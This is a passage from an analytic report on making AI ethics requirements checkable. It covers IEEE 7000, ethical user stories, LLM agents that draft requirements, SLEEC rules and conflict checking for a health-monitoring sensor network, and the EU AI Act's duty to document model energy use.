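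| Value hierarchy | **Value:** a fair trial. **Norm:** the defence can check what a witness said. **Design requirement:** every sentence attributed to a witness links to the matching seconds of audio. |
| Ethical user story | **Story:** as a witness, I want to hear the audio behind each sentence attributed to me, so that I can correct it before I sign. **Test:** at least 45 of 50 volunteers find and correct an error planted in their own statement. |
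| IEEE 7000 | **Core value:** being understood. **Value quality:** dialect does not change the meaning. **Ethical value requirement:** reports on dialect speakers contain no more errors per page than other reports. **Threat:** the training data contains little dialect. **System requirement:** the tool marks doubtful passages for replay. **Organisational measure:** officers get time to replay them. |

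In 2013, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel set out the value hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Each step down makes the value more specific to a particular use, and each item exists for the sake of the one above it. Each step requires judgement, so two people who both want a fair trial could disagree about the norm. One might accept links to the audio, while the other might insist that the tool always quote witnesses and never paraphrase them. Writing out the hierarchy makes it easier to see where they disagree.

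The hierarchy also helps a team find gaps in its requirements. A link can lead to the right ten seconds of audio even when the sentence in the report distorts them. The design requirement in the table therefore doesn't fully satisfy its norm unless the defence has time to listen, so a team might add a limit on distorted sentences. Some researchers write norms as formal rules that a program can check. But the hierarchy doesn't determine whose values belong at the top.

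Agile software teams, which build in short cycles, often write requirements as user stories. Each story starts with a person, in the form "As a ..., I want to ..., so that ...", and the team agrees on tests to confirm it. In *Making ethics practical*, Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024) adapted this format to ethics because many developers already know it. They developed the idea over three rounds, using 689 user stories from students and industry. This is good evidence that people can write ethical user stories, but even a well-written story may not change the product.

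Teams can use ECCOLA, a deck of 21 AI ethics cards in eight themes, to prompt ethical user stories. *ECCOLA* (2020) advises teams to pick the relevant cards for each cycle. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) describes the cards' use in a project to digitalise a passenger terminal, where the researchers wrote stories from workshop notes in a process they call ad hoc. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* says ethical user stories make requirements traceable in both directions but are hard to scale to larger projects.

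The choice of person matters because "As an officer, I want to edit the draft" and "As a witness, I want to correct the draft" lead to different software. The template does not require a team to write the witness's story.

IEEE 7000, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, covers the whole process from values to system requirements. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains its steps. A facilitator called a Value Lead brings the project team together with a broad group of stakeholders, who answer three questions based on ethical theories. The utilitarian question is which values the system would affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale. For Police2Report, an answer might weigh the hours saved against a transcription error that recurs in thousands of reports. The virtue ethics question is how the system would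 affect people's character in the long term, and an answer might be that officers listen less carefully when software takes the notes. The duty ethics question is which personal principles the team wants to preserve in society, and one might be that nobody should be held responsible for words they didn't say.

The team groups the answers into core values and the qualities that support or undermine them, and fills gaps from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups. Their criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and whether the environment is "maximally preserved". Next, the team translates each value quality into an ethical value requirement, considers what could prevent the system from meeting it, and designs a control against each threat. The team records every step, from values to controls, in a numbered Value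 Register.

IEEE 7000 has an advantage over the other techniques here because an ethical value requirement can apply to the organisation as well as the software. For example, marking doubtful passages achieves little if officers have no time to replay them. But Spiekermann and Winkler allow teams to qualify these requirements with adjectives such as "easy" and treat measurable thresholds as optional, so the requirements may still not be verifiable.

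### What the trials of IEEE 7000 measured

The most detailed trial tested the three questions rather than the whole standard. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) studied 71 information systems students who worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. The students first wrote a product roadmap, a plan of features and technologies that is common in industry. After six hours of teaching on the ethical theories, they answered the three questions about the same product.

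The roadmaps contained no adverse effects at all. The ethical questions produced an average of ten per participant or team. The roadmaps also contained about five ideas related to values, and the ethical questions added about 18 new ones. (The researchers left out ideas that a student had already mentioned.)

The instructions explain part of the contrast between zero and ten. For the roadmap, the students considered technology, competitors and presumed user needs, whereas the utilitarian question explicitly called for harms. A roadmap with the added instruction "list what could go wrong" would have been a better comparison. All students also did the tasks in the same order. Nobody built the products, so the trial shows that the questions help people think of harms, but not that they lead to better systems. Even with the ethical questions, only 1.1 per cent of the value ideas were environmental,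 so a team concerned with environmental well-being would need to raise it separately.

Spiekermann and Winkler also warn that lists of principles can narrow people's thinking. In an exercise about a fashion shop that wanted to track the location of older customers, students who had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Students who had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers named helpfulness as the main value. The visit may explain more of this difference than the list does, but the exercise is still a reason to be careful with the CSIRO interviews, whose participants received a summary of the eight Australian principles beforehand.

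There is less evidence from working organisations. In a telemedicine case, managers were reluctant to change their aims because they had already fixed the business purpose. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform estimated that the method would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and wanted to use it again. In IEEE Europe's interview *IEEE 7000 in practice*, a consultant describes workshops for an Austrian education provider's new business software, which includes an AI assistant. The consultant, who ran the workshops, credits them with building trust, including with the works council, but gives no measurements. Independent trials would be more convincing, because Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard during its drafting and the consultancy uses the standard in its business.

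The results also need to be recorded in the project's documents. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, propose combining two existing methods. PerSpecML guides a team through 60 concerns about a machine-learning system, and AMDiRE provides linked documents on why the system exists, what it must do and how it will do it. The researchers plan to add societal and environmental well-being, which they call underrepresented. The proposal is untested, and its worked example, a hiring platform, shows that organizing requirements well doesn't guarantee that they are good. One entry asks for a plain-language explanation of every decision, which a tester can check for. Another requires only that the system comply with the EU AI Act, so somebody still has to work out what that means for the software.

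### A language model as ethics advocate

Workshops and interviews take time, so some researchers have a language model write the first draft of the requirements. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) presents a system of four agents, each a language model instructed to play one role. One drafts requirements from a short description of the product, one checks their quality, one criticises them as an "ethics advocate", and one writes the final version. The system allows at most two rounds of criticism so that the agents don't keep adding requirements.

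The researchers tested it on a detector of fake Arabic product reviews and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language. For each, they interviewed one researcher who had worked on the system, using 12 ECCOLA cards on transparency, fairness and data. The interviews lasted 30 and 35 minutes and produced 8 and 13 requirements. The researchers then counted how many of these the agents had also found, and gave the same model a single prompt for comparison.

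| | Found in the interview | Found by the agents | Found by the single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-review detector | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Sign-language app | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 14 |

The agents and the single prompt both captured two-thirds of the interview requirements. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the agents did better, with 81 per cent against 75 per cent, but those percentages count every generated item that matches an interview requirement, so a requirement that the agents restate three times counts three times.

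The agents were more useful for finding requirements the interviews had missed. They contributed 16 relevant requirements that the single prompt had not produced, such as an incident response plan, while the single prompt contributed five of its own. But both missed the requirement that everyone who supplies data for the sign-language app sign a consent form, and the rule to ignore expressions that have different meanings in different Arabic dialects. A developer who has worked with the data knows about such problems, but a short summary may not give a model enough information to identify them.

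The results also varied between runs. In one run, the single prompt produced a requirement that the sign-language training data include women wearing hijabs and niqabs. This requirement didn't appear consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt with a different random seed, and the agents didn't include it in the run the researchers analysed. The reported scores come from one run per product with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. Current models may well capture more, but a team would still need several runs to know what a single draft leaves out.

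Numbers in the drafts need particular care. The researchers had not told the agents how to handle thresholds, so the agents sometimes left a placeholder and sometimes supplied a figure, such as a 72-hour limit for answering appeals against a fake-review label. This limit is verifiable, but none of the people who would have to wait for an answer had agreed to it. In a police report tool, an invented error limit could look just as precise and enter the specification unquestioned.

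### Who is in the room

The agents' score also depends on the interviews they were measured against. A perfect score would mean that the agents had identified everything one developer mentioned in a half-hour interview. The same objection applies to elicitation in general, because its results reflect whoever takes part.

The objection applies strongly to the Dutch study. None of its ten participants was a witness, suspect, defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge, although the main open question was whether a report would hold up later in the legal process.

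Consulting a different group can bring out other concerns. At the UK workshop, Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics to discuss racial bias in 13 police uses of AI. Mixed groups rated each use as low, medium or unacceptable risk. One group rated transcribing or translating calls, statements and interviews as low risk, three rated it medium and one rated it unacceptable. Participants worried that the software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, and that cultural misunderstandings would harm Black people in particular. They wanted human checks, consent, and control for the victim or witness, including the ability to stop the recording and go back.

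In the Dutch requirements, only the officer who uses the software has "control", whereas in the British ones the person speaking has it too. The two exercises covered different tools in different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a group that included no witnesses could easily overlook the need for a stop button for the witness. Jorgensen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of a crime-mapping application in which community members were more likely than domain experts to question the tool's basic purpose.

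The usual reply is that wider participation and repeated rounds correct the bias, and the workshop supports the claim about participation to some extent. But its organisers recruited mainly through the networks of a police race action plan, and one participant noted that young people were missing. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked technical knowledge, while police participants with similar knowledge seemed to need less. Wider participation also exposes disagreements without resolving them, so somebody still has to decide what to do about a use that one group finds low-risk and another unacceptable.

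More rounds help only if the people affected can report what went wrong. An officer who dislikes a draft can complain at the next demonstration, but a suspect whose words the tool distorted will not be there, and ten more interviews with the same ten people would not change that. One remedy is to consult those affected directly, as Amsterdam did with welfare recipients about a screening system.

Another option is to collect evidence from use. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the approach behind IEEE 7000 to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot, to identify which values mattered and how the chatbot undermined them. The police could similarly compare drafts with the statements witnesses sign, and record which sentences defence lawyers dispute. This would give absent people some influence over the next version, but it would miss errors that a tired witness signed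 without noticing.

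## Values as checkable rules in a health-monitoring system

Most of the requirements from the Dutch police interviews were still too vague to check. Some researchers write ethical requirements in a language precise enough that a program can check them for contradictions. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a body sensor network, a set of wearable sensors that monitors a patient's health. The paper focuses most on the patient's autonomy.

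The network is a prototype that several research groups use as a test case. According to the Normative Requirements Repository's *BSN (Body Sensor Network)*, a page in an online collection of ethical rule sets, five sensors measure heart activity, blood oxygen, temperature, blood pressure and blood glucose. A central hub combines the readings and classifies the patient's risk as low, moderate or high. The system adapts while running, for example when the patient changes what it may monitor.

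### From autonomy to consent

Silva Junior and colleagues start with ordinary requirements elicitation, then ask which ethical principles each system capability affects. Because health data is sensitive, privacy and autonomy come first. The system must therefore respect patients' informed choices, monitor only what they have authorised, and act promptly when they change their minds.

The researchers then draw a goal model, a diagram that connects what people want from a system with the tasks that achieve it. Functional goals describe the service, such as monitoring vital signs. Adaptation goals describe how the system should change when circumstances do. The researchers add normative goals, which express values. For each normative goal, they record the underlying principle, its legal or ethical source, and a proxy for the principle. They use consent as the proxy for autonomy because no sensor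 can detect autonomy. A program then uses fixed templates to translate the goals and tasks into rules.

| Step | Result for patient autonomy |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | The patient decides which vital signs the system may monitor. |
| Normative goal | "Vital Signs Consent": the system monitors only the signs the patient has authorised. |
| Proxy | Consent or assent |
| Tasks | Explain the purpose and procedure; obtain consent to full tracking; apply a partial-tracking profile if the patient restricts it. |
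| Rule | When the system meets a patient who has been informed and consents to full tracking, it completes the task of obtaining consent. |

The rule in the last row comes from filling in the template for this kind of goal with the details the researchers recorded. It is much narrower than the first row. It applies only to a patient who says yes, so other rules have to protect a patient who says no.

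### How to read a SLEEC rule

The rules are written in SLEEC, a formal language introduced in 2023 and named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express. It grew out of a method that researchers at the University of York and their collaborators published in 2022. In this method, ethicists, lawyers and engineers list the relevant principles and the machine's capabilities, draft rules, and revise them until they find no more conflicts. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the full process, from listing capabilities to verifying the finished design.

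The first line below is a rule from the body sensor study. The second is an invented exception.

when AdaptationExecuted then ExplainAdaptation within 2 minutes

unless patientAsleep then ExplainLater

"When" introduces the trigger, "then" the required response and "within" the deadline. Names that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at a particular moment, while those that start with a small letter are measures, such as whether the patient is asleep, which the system can look up at any time. "Unless" introduces an exception that replaces or cancels the response. The system therefore has two minutes to explain a change in its behaviour, but it waits if the patient is asleep.

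A rule can have several exceptions, and if more than one applies, the last takes priority, so their order is an ethical decision. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. Under one rule, the robot encourages a patient who does too few repetitions. If it has already done so, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. That exception comes last, so it overrides the encouragement.

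### Two kinds of conflict

Rules written by a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer may be sensible individually but impossible to obey together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines such conflicts using traces, which are timelines of events and of the measures' values at each moment. A rule set allows every trace that breaks none of its rules.

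A rule has a vacuous conflict if no allowed trace contains its trigger, so triggering it always leads to a breach. For example, one rule might require a dressing robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user, while another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. The robot can obey both rules only if no dressed user ever makes a request.

A situational conflict arises only in some circumstances, when the system has broken no rule so far but, once a particular rule is triggered, anything it does next will break one. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot. If someone is lying on the floor and doesn't assent to a call for help, the robot must not call emergency support for four minutes. If the smoke alarm sounds, it must call within two. The robot can easily obey either rule alone, but if the alarm sounds one minute after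 the fall, it must call by the third minute and must not call before the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute.

Feng and colleagues built a tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, that translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to look for such histories. It also finds redundant rules. The tool can check whether the rules are too restrictive if someone describes a behaviour the system must be capable of, and whether they are insufficient if someone describes a behaviour the rules should prevent.

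The check for restrictiveness exposed a serious fault in the home-care robot's rules. They used assent as a proxy for autonomy, so the robot could not call for help unless the person assented. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would have left them on the floor without calling. The repaired rule bans the call only if the person responds and does not assent. The robot therefore also needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking whether they are okay and checking for a reply.

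### Outdoor monitoring after a change of consent

In the body sensor network, Silva Junior and colleagues found a situational conflict between two rules:

when StartTrackVitalsOutdoors then PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors within 300 seconds

when AchievedApplyConsentPartialTrackingProtocol then not PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors

The first rule gives the system five minutes to start outdoor monitoring once it has begun the task. The second blocks that monitoring when the system applies a new profile that limits what it may track. If a patient goes for a walk and restricts consent after outdoor monitoring starts, the system must either keep monitoring against the patient's wishes or stop and miss its monitoring goal.

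In Feng and colleagues' notation, a response without a time limit applies only at the moment of the trigger. The two rules, read strictly, therefore conflict only if the new profile takes effect just as the five minutes run out. If it takes effect after two minutes, the system could wait one second, begin outdoor monitoring and satisfy both rules, even though the patient has just restricted that monitoring. The second rule needs a duration, such as "until the patient consents again", to express what consent means.

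People have to settle the conflicts that the tool reports. Silva Junior and colleagues gave the goal model and the diagnosis to two requirements engineering experts and the network's engineer. The engineer explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system and undermine its main purpose. The researchers describe three possible compromises: mask the patient's identity, keep the data from reaching the central hub, or continue collecting data but suspend its use. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of profile.

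The conflict disappeared because the group deleted the rule that protected the patient's choice. CSIRO's advice that a team should revise or remove a requirement it can't verify carries the same risk. The compromise has some merit, because a patient who wanted privacy gets most of it if the readings never leave the sensors. Anonymisation alone offers less privacy, because the hub must identify the patient when it detects an emergency. But the system still measures patients who wanted it to stop.

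The group could also have treated the sensors as the problem. Calinescu and colleagues describe a process in which a team that can't reconcile its rules with the machine's capabilities goes back and changes the capabilities, and cancels the project if that fails. They count cancellation as a positive outcome. By that standard, a medical sensor that can't be switched off when a patient withdraws consent lacks a capability it needs, and the engineers should try to redesign it before they weaken the requirement.

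### Hard and soft ethical constraints

Silva Junior and colleagues suggest using the distinction between hard and soft ethics to decide what a negotiation may change. Hard ethics imposes constraints that nobody may trade away, such as safety and certification. Soft ethics covers values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which people may interpret according to context and weigh against other goals.

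The distinction between hard and soft ethics is useful in principle because it keeps engineers from negotiating over safety requirements such as protection from electrocution. But consent doesn't fit neatly under soft ethics. The researchers classify the consent goal as ethical, legal and social, and list healthcare and data-protection regulations among its sources. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom they cite for the distinction, uses "soft ethics" for choices that go beyond what the law requires. By that definition, any legal duty to honour a withdrawal of consent is a hard constraint that the group had no authority to negotiate away.

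Experts also disagree about which values a rule promotes. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four researchers who had published on SLEEC to review a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data if the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. One expert argued that this clause reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two thought it preserved autonomy. The team followed the first expert and removed the autonomy label from the clause. The robot behaves the same either way, but under the scheme of Silva Junior and colleagues, whether a later team may relax the rule could depend on the label.

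### What the consent formula leaves open

The record of the consent goal contains both a definition in English and a formal one. The English definition limits monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised. The formula is:

∀s ∈ Sensors : (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

The formula requires that, for every sensor s, if the consent status is "full" and the patient hasn't authorised s, the system doesn't monitor s. In logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so when the status is anything other than "full", the formula allows the system to monitor any sensor. The table applies the formula to a system that always monitors all five sensors.

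| Consent status | Sensors the patient has authorised | Formula satisfied? | Consent respected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All five | Yes | Yes |
| Partial | Thermometer only | Yes | No |
| Withdrawn | None | Yes | No |

Even the first row does not protect the patient. If full consent means that the patient has authorised every sensor, the formula has no unauthorised sensors to restrict, and a system that ignored consent altogether could always satisfy the formula.

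This may be a simple slip, since the English definition is right. It is also easy to repair:

∀s ∈ Sensors : Monitor(s) ⇒ s ∈ AuthorizedSensors

The system may now monitor a sensor only if the patient has authorised it, whatever the status. When the patient withdraws consent, the list of authorised sensors becomes empty and all monitoring has to stop.

The conflict check was unlikely to catch the slip because the published templates build the rules from a goal's condition and events, and none of them uses the formal definition. A check for insufficiency could reveal the same gap in the rules, but only if somebody had described monitoring after withdrawal as a behaviour to prevent.

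The repaired formula still covers only part of autonomy. It relies on the list of authorised sensors being accurate, so it is satisfied even if a nurse ticks every box for a patient who didn't understand the question. It doesn't specify how long an authorisation lasts. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people may need to renew consent only every few days or weeks, while a machine makes decisions in fractions of a second, so engineers must decide how often the machine should check for consent. The formula also doesn't cover what happens to readings collected before the patient withdrew consent, or whether the patient could refuse monitoring without losing care.

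An earlier rule set for the same network raises the more basic question of whose consent counts. The Normative Requirements Repository contains a rule that prevents the removal of the sensors without the caregiver's consent, even if the patient wants them off. A comment beside one of the concerns states that patients should not be able to remove the sensors by themselves. This may be appropriate for someone with advanced dementia, but the rule does not take into account the patient's capacity to decide. Another rule makes it easy for patients to stop monitoring unless their risk is higher than a constant called "autonomyConcern". The published file does not give this constant a value, so it does not specify how much risk a patient may choose to accept.

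These rules were written carefully by two engineers and two people with expertise in moral psychology, one of whom also had expertise in law. Feng and colleagues ran their tool on the 29 rules and found three gaps but no conflicts. For some of the concerns the tool raised, those present had to discuss at length whether letting patients disconnect their sensors was bad behaviour. A solver can't answer that question, because a rule set that always defers to the patient and one that always defers to the caregiver can both be consistent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives SLEEC rules a logical form that standard solvers can use, still calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

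### How many problems the tool found

Feng and colleagues carried out the largest evaluation of the conflict checks, covering 233 rules for nine systems, including the body sensor network, the home-care robot and a drone that detects tree diseases. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They first reviewed the rules by hand, and the tool then analysed each set in under a minute.

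| Problem | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Rules too restrictive | 2 |
| Rules insufficient | 38 |

The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence for the tool, because a careful group had already looked for problems and missed them. Most of the conflicts depended on two or three measures out of dozens, a kind of combination people overlook. The tool reported more gaps than conflicts, but the number of gaps is harder to interpret because it depends on which undesirable behaviours the participants wrote down. The participants also rejected six of the gaps as spurious.

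In this evaluation, participants usually fixed a problem by adding a rule (60 per cent of changes) or refining one (23 per cent). Only 10 per cent of changes deleted a rule, so the deletion in the outdoor monitoring case is not the usual result of conflict checking.

The evidence has some limits. All eight rule writers co-authored the paper, although the researchers kept them separate from the tool's developers. The tool also misses one class of situational conflict, in which no single response is directly blocked, so conflicts may remain even when it reports none. Nobody compared the systems' behaviour before and after the repairs.

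*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a later version of the tool that leaves irrelevant measures out of its explanations. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved problems faster with the new version than with the old one. The study can't show how much the better explanations helped, because it had only four participants and only the new version had auto-completion.

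The 2026 body sensor study is smaller still, with one system and one negotiation session. It shows that a team can trace a value through goals and tasks to rules, and that a solver can then find a conflict. Silva Junior and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. No patients took part in the negotiation, so the study doesn't show whether patients would accept the compromise or feel more in control of their care.

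### Whether the machine obeys its rules

A machine can break its rules even when they are consistent with one another. Getir Yaman (2025) therefore adds a second step, which checks the developers' model of the machine's behaviour against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this step with a design in which the home-care robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The check produced a timeline in which the robot called for help after five minutes, although the rule allowed only four.

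Such a check covers every behaviour in the model, which no amount of testing could do. But the result is only as reliable as the model's description of the machine. Existing tools can generate code from a verified model, which keeps the control logic close to it. A learned component's behaviour, however, comes from training data, and the model can only include an assumption about it. The proof may show that the robot calls for help within four minutes of detecting a fall, but not that it detects the fall. Calinescu and colleagues recommend including compliant and non-compliant situations in the training data, but this doesn't guarantee that a system will follow the rule.

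The usual answer is to enforce the rules while the machine is running. De Sanctis and colleagues put a separate program between the robot's sensors and its actions. The program reads the current conditions, determines which rules apply and sends the robot the required response, which overrides the robot's plan. The planner can then be an unverified learned system, as long as it can't bypass the program.

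They tested this with 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and the program chose the expected response every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but sets of a realistic size caused little delay.

The perfect score shows that the program applies its rules correctly. The researchers derived the expected responses from the same rules, so the test couldn't reveal a bad rule. They also supplied the conditions directly instead of using the robot's perception. They demonstrated one of the nine rules on a real humanoid robot, with a prototype that didn't yet support time limits. A rule that suspends exercise when a patient is hurt still needs a component to detect this, and if that component is learned, its reliability has to be tested statistically.

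Consent in the body sensor network is easier to enforce in this respect, because software can compare each reading with the patient's current list of authorised sensors without interpreting a face or a voice. A verifiable requirement could be, for example, that the hub receives no reading from an unauthorised sensor more than 60 seconds after the patient changes the list. The log would show every breach. To find out whether the rule supports autonomy, a team would also have to give the device to patients, ask them to change what it monitors, and see how many can do it without help.

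## Environmental well-being, energy use and the EU AI Act

No sensor can detect autonomy, so the body sensor team used consent as a proxy. Environmental well-being looks easier to check because electricity has a standard unit and data centres already have meters. The European Union began with a general principle in 2019, and its AI Act now requires some AI companies to document how much energy their models use, though it doesn't limit the amount.

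### From seven requirements to binding law

An independent expert group set up by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group received more than 500 comments on its first draft and settled on seven requirements, which CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, lists in its account of the launch. Most of the seven are closer to principles than to requirements, because a system can't clearly fail them.

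The sixth requirement is societal and environmental well-being. PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being* quotes the experts, who want developers to treat society, "other sentient beings and the environment" as stakeholders throughout a system's life. They add that AI should ideally benefit all human beings, including future generations, and the Australian government later used almost the same words. The experts set no level of benefit or harm at which a system would fail the requirement.

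The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as remote biometric identification, many medical devices and safety components for lifts. The table compares the seven requirements with the amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| 2019 requirement | Counterpart in the AI Act |
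|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding for high-risk systems: people must be able to oversee them. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding for high-risk systems: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding for high-risk systems: quality criteria for training and test data. Privacy itself stays under data protection law. |
| Transparency | Binding: documentation for high-risk systems, disclosure for chatbots, and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. |
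| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly binding: providers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data and correct it. Diverse teams and inclusive design are voluntary. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary, apart from bans on certain harmful practices and a duty to document the energy use of general-purpose models. |
| Accountability | Binding for high-risk systems: a quality management system and a signed declaration of conformity, with fines for breaches. |

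Most of these duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as biometrics, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's first article names environmental protection among the interests the law should protect, and its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to the environment. That definition covers incidents and malfunctions, such as a faulty control system that releases chemicals into a river, but not high electricity use by a system that works perfectly. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the risks that the high-risk rules address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency, but it doesn't list energy use.

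Article 95 leaves the rest to voluntary codes of conduct. The Commission's AI Office and the member states must help organisations draw up codes on, among other things, assessing and minimising the effect of AI on environmental sustainability. The codes can also include parts of the 2019 guidelines. Under the Act, the codes should have clear objectives and key performance indicators. This is the closest the Act comes to an acceptance criterion for environmental harm, but organisations don't have to adopt the codes. The Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the codes work.

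### The duty to document energy use

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can serve many different tasks. Since August 2025, companies that provide them have had to keep technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A company that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the documentation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

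An official can easily check that the number exists, but not whether it is right or comparable with another company's. The Act doesn't specify whether the figure should include cooling, idle machines, failed training runs or the energy used to answer queries. It lists the figure with other details of the model and its development, next to the computing power used for training, which suggests that training is the main concern. Yet *TokenPowerBench* (2025) repeats an Amazon estimate that running models takes more than 90 per cent of the energy. That estimate dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, so the share may well be different now, but a figure for training alone would leave out a large part of the total.

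The Commission can close some of these gaps, because the Act empowers it to set measurement methods that make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". Closing the others would require a change in the law. Authorities must keep the documentation confidential. Model providers don't have to include energy figures in the information they give to companies building on their models, so a hospital choosing between two chatbots has no right under the Act to know which uses less energy. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to document energy use at all, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

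This modest duty has a reasonable defence. To set an energy limit in 2024, legislators would have had to pick a number before anyone had agreed on how to measure energy use, and a badly chosen limit could have ruled out useful models or permitted everything.

### How a harmonised standard makes a duty checkable

Many duties in the Act are as vague as "The software shall be reliable". For example, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The EU usually addresses this with a harmonised standard, a detailed technical document that the Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write. The Commission then assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers.

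Companies can ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but this often takes more work. A company that makes a biometric system, for example, can assess the system itself if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it has to bring in an outside assessor.

Work on the standards has been slow. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, shows that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first standard appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that it gained legal effect on 14 October. The others were still in development that month. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to a code of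 practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

EN 18286 covers quality management, the way a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor can therefore check whether a company has a procedure for managing risk, but as with the Australian guidance, this check does not show whether the system does any good.

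The Act requires the Commission to request standardisation documents on reporting and documentation that would help reduce the resources high-risk systems consume, and on developing general-purpose models energy-efficiently. These documents can make reported figures comparable, but they can't set a legal limit on energy use, because a harmonised standard only spells out duties already in the law, and the Act contains no duty to use less energy.

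The most relevant project is prEN 18287, on evaluating the environmental impact of AI systems. According to StandICT.eu, it will contain a common calculation method, reporting guidelines, and advice on reducing the impact. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the draft to October 2026 and gives its scope as a system's whole life cycle, from conception to disposal. Earlier preparatory work includes CEN-CENELEC's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a technical report with no link to any EU law, and an overview of possible metrics published by ISO (2025). Several other organisations are developing their own methods, and ITU's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* (2026) is an attempt to coordinate them.

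The people who write these documents will make ethical decisions, such as whether to count the water that cools a data centre. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the process more open. Environmental groups need to see the drafts to be able to object to omissions.

### Choosing a unit and a boundary

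Anyone who measures the energy use of an AI service has to choose a unit, such as energy per query, per user or per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Energy per token is useful to engineers comparing two chips. It is less useful to someone who wants an answer, because one model may need 200 tokens to solve a problem and another 5,000.

Energy use also varies from query to query. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) sampled the power draw of a single graphics processor every tenth of a second while it ran language models. Nearly all the energy went into writing the answer rather than reading the question. Energy use rose roughly in proportion to the length of the answer and the size of the model. A ten-page answer may therefore use twenty times as much energy as a half-page one, even though each counts as one query.

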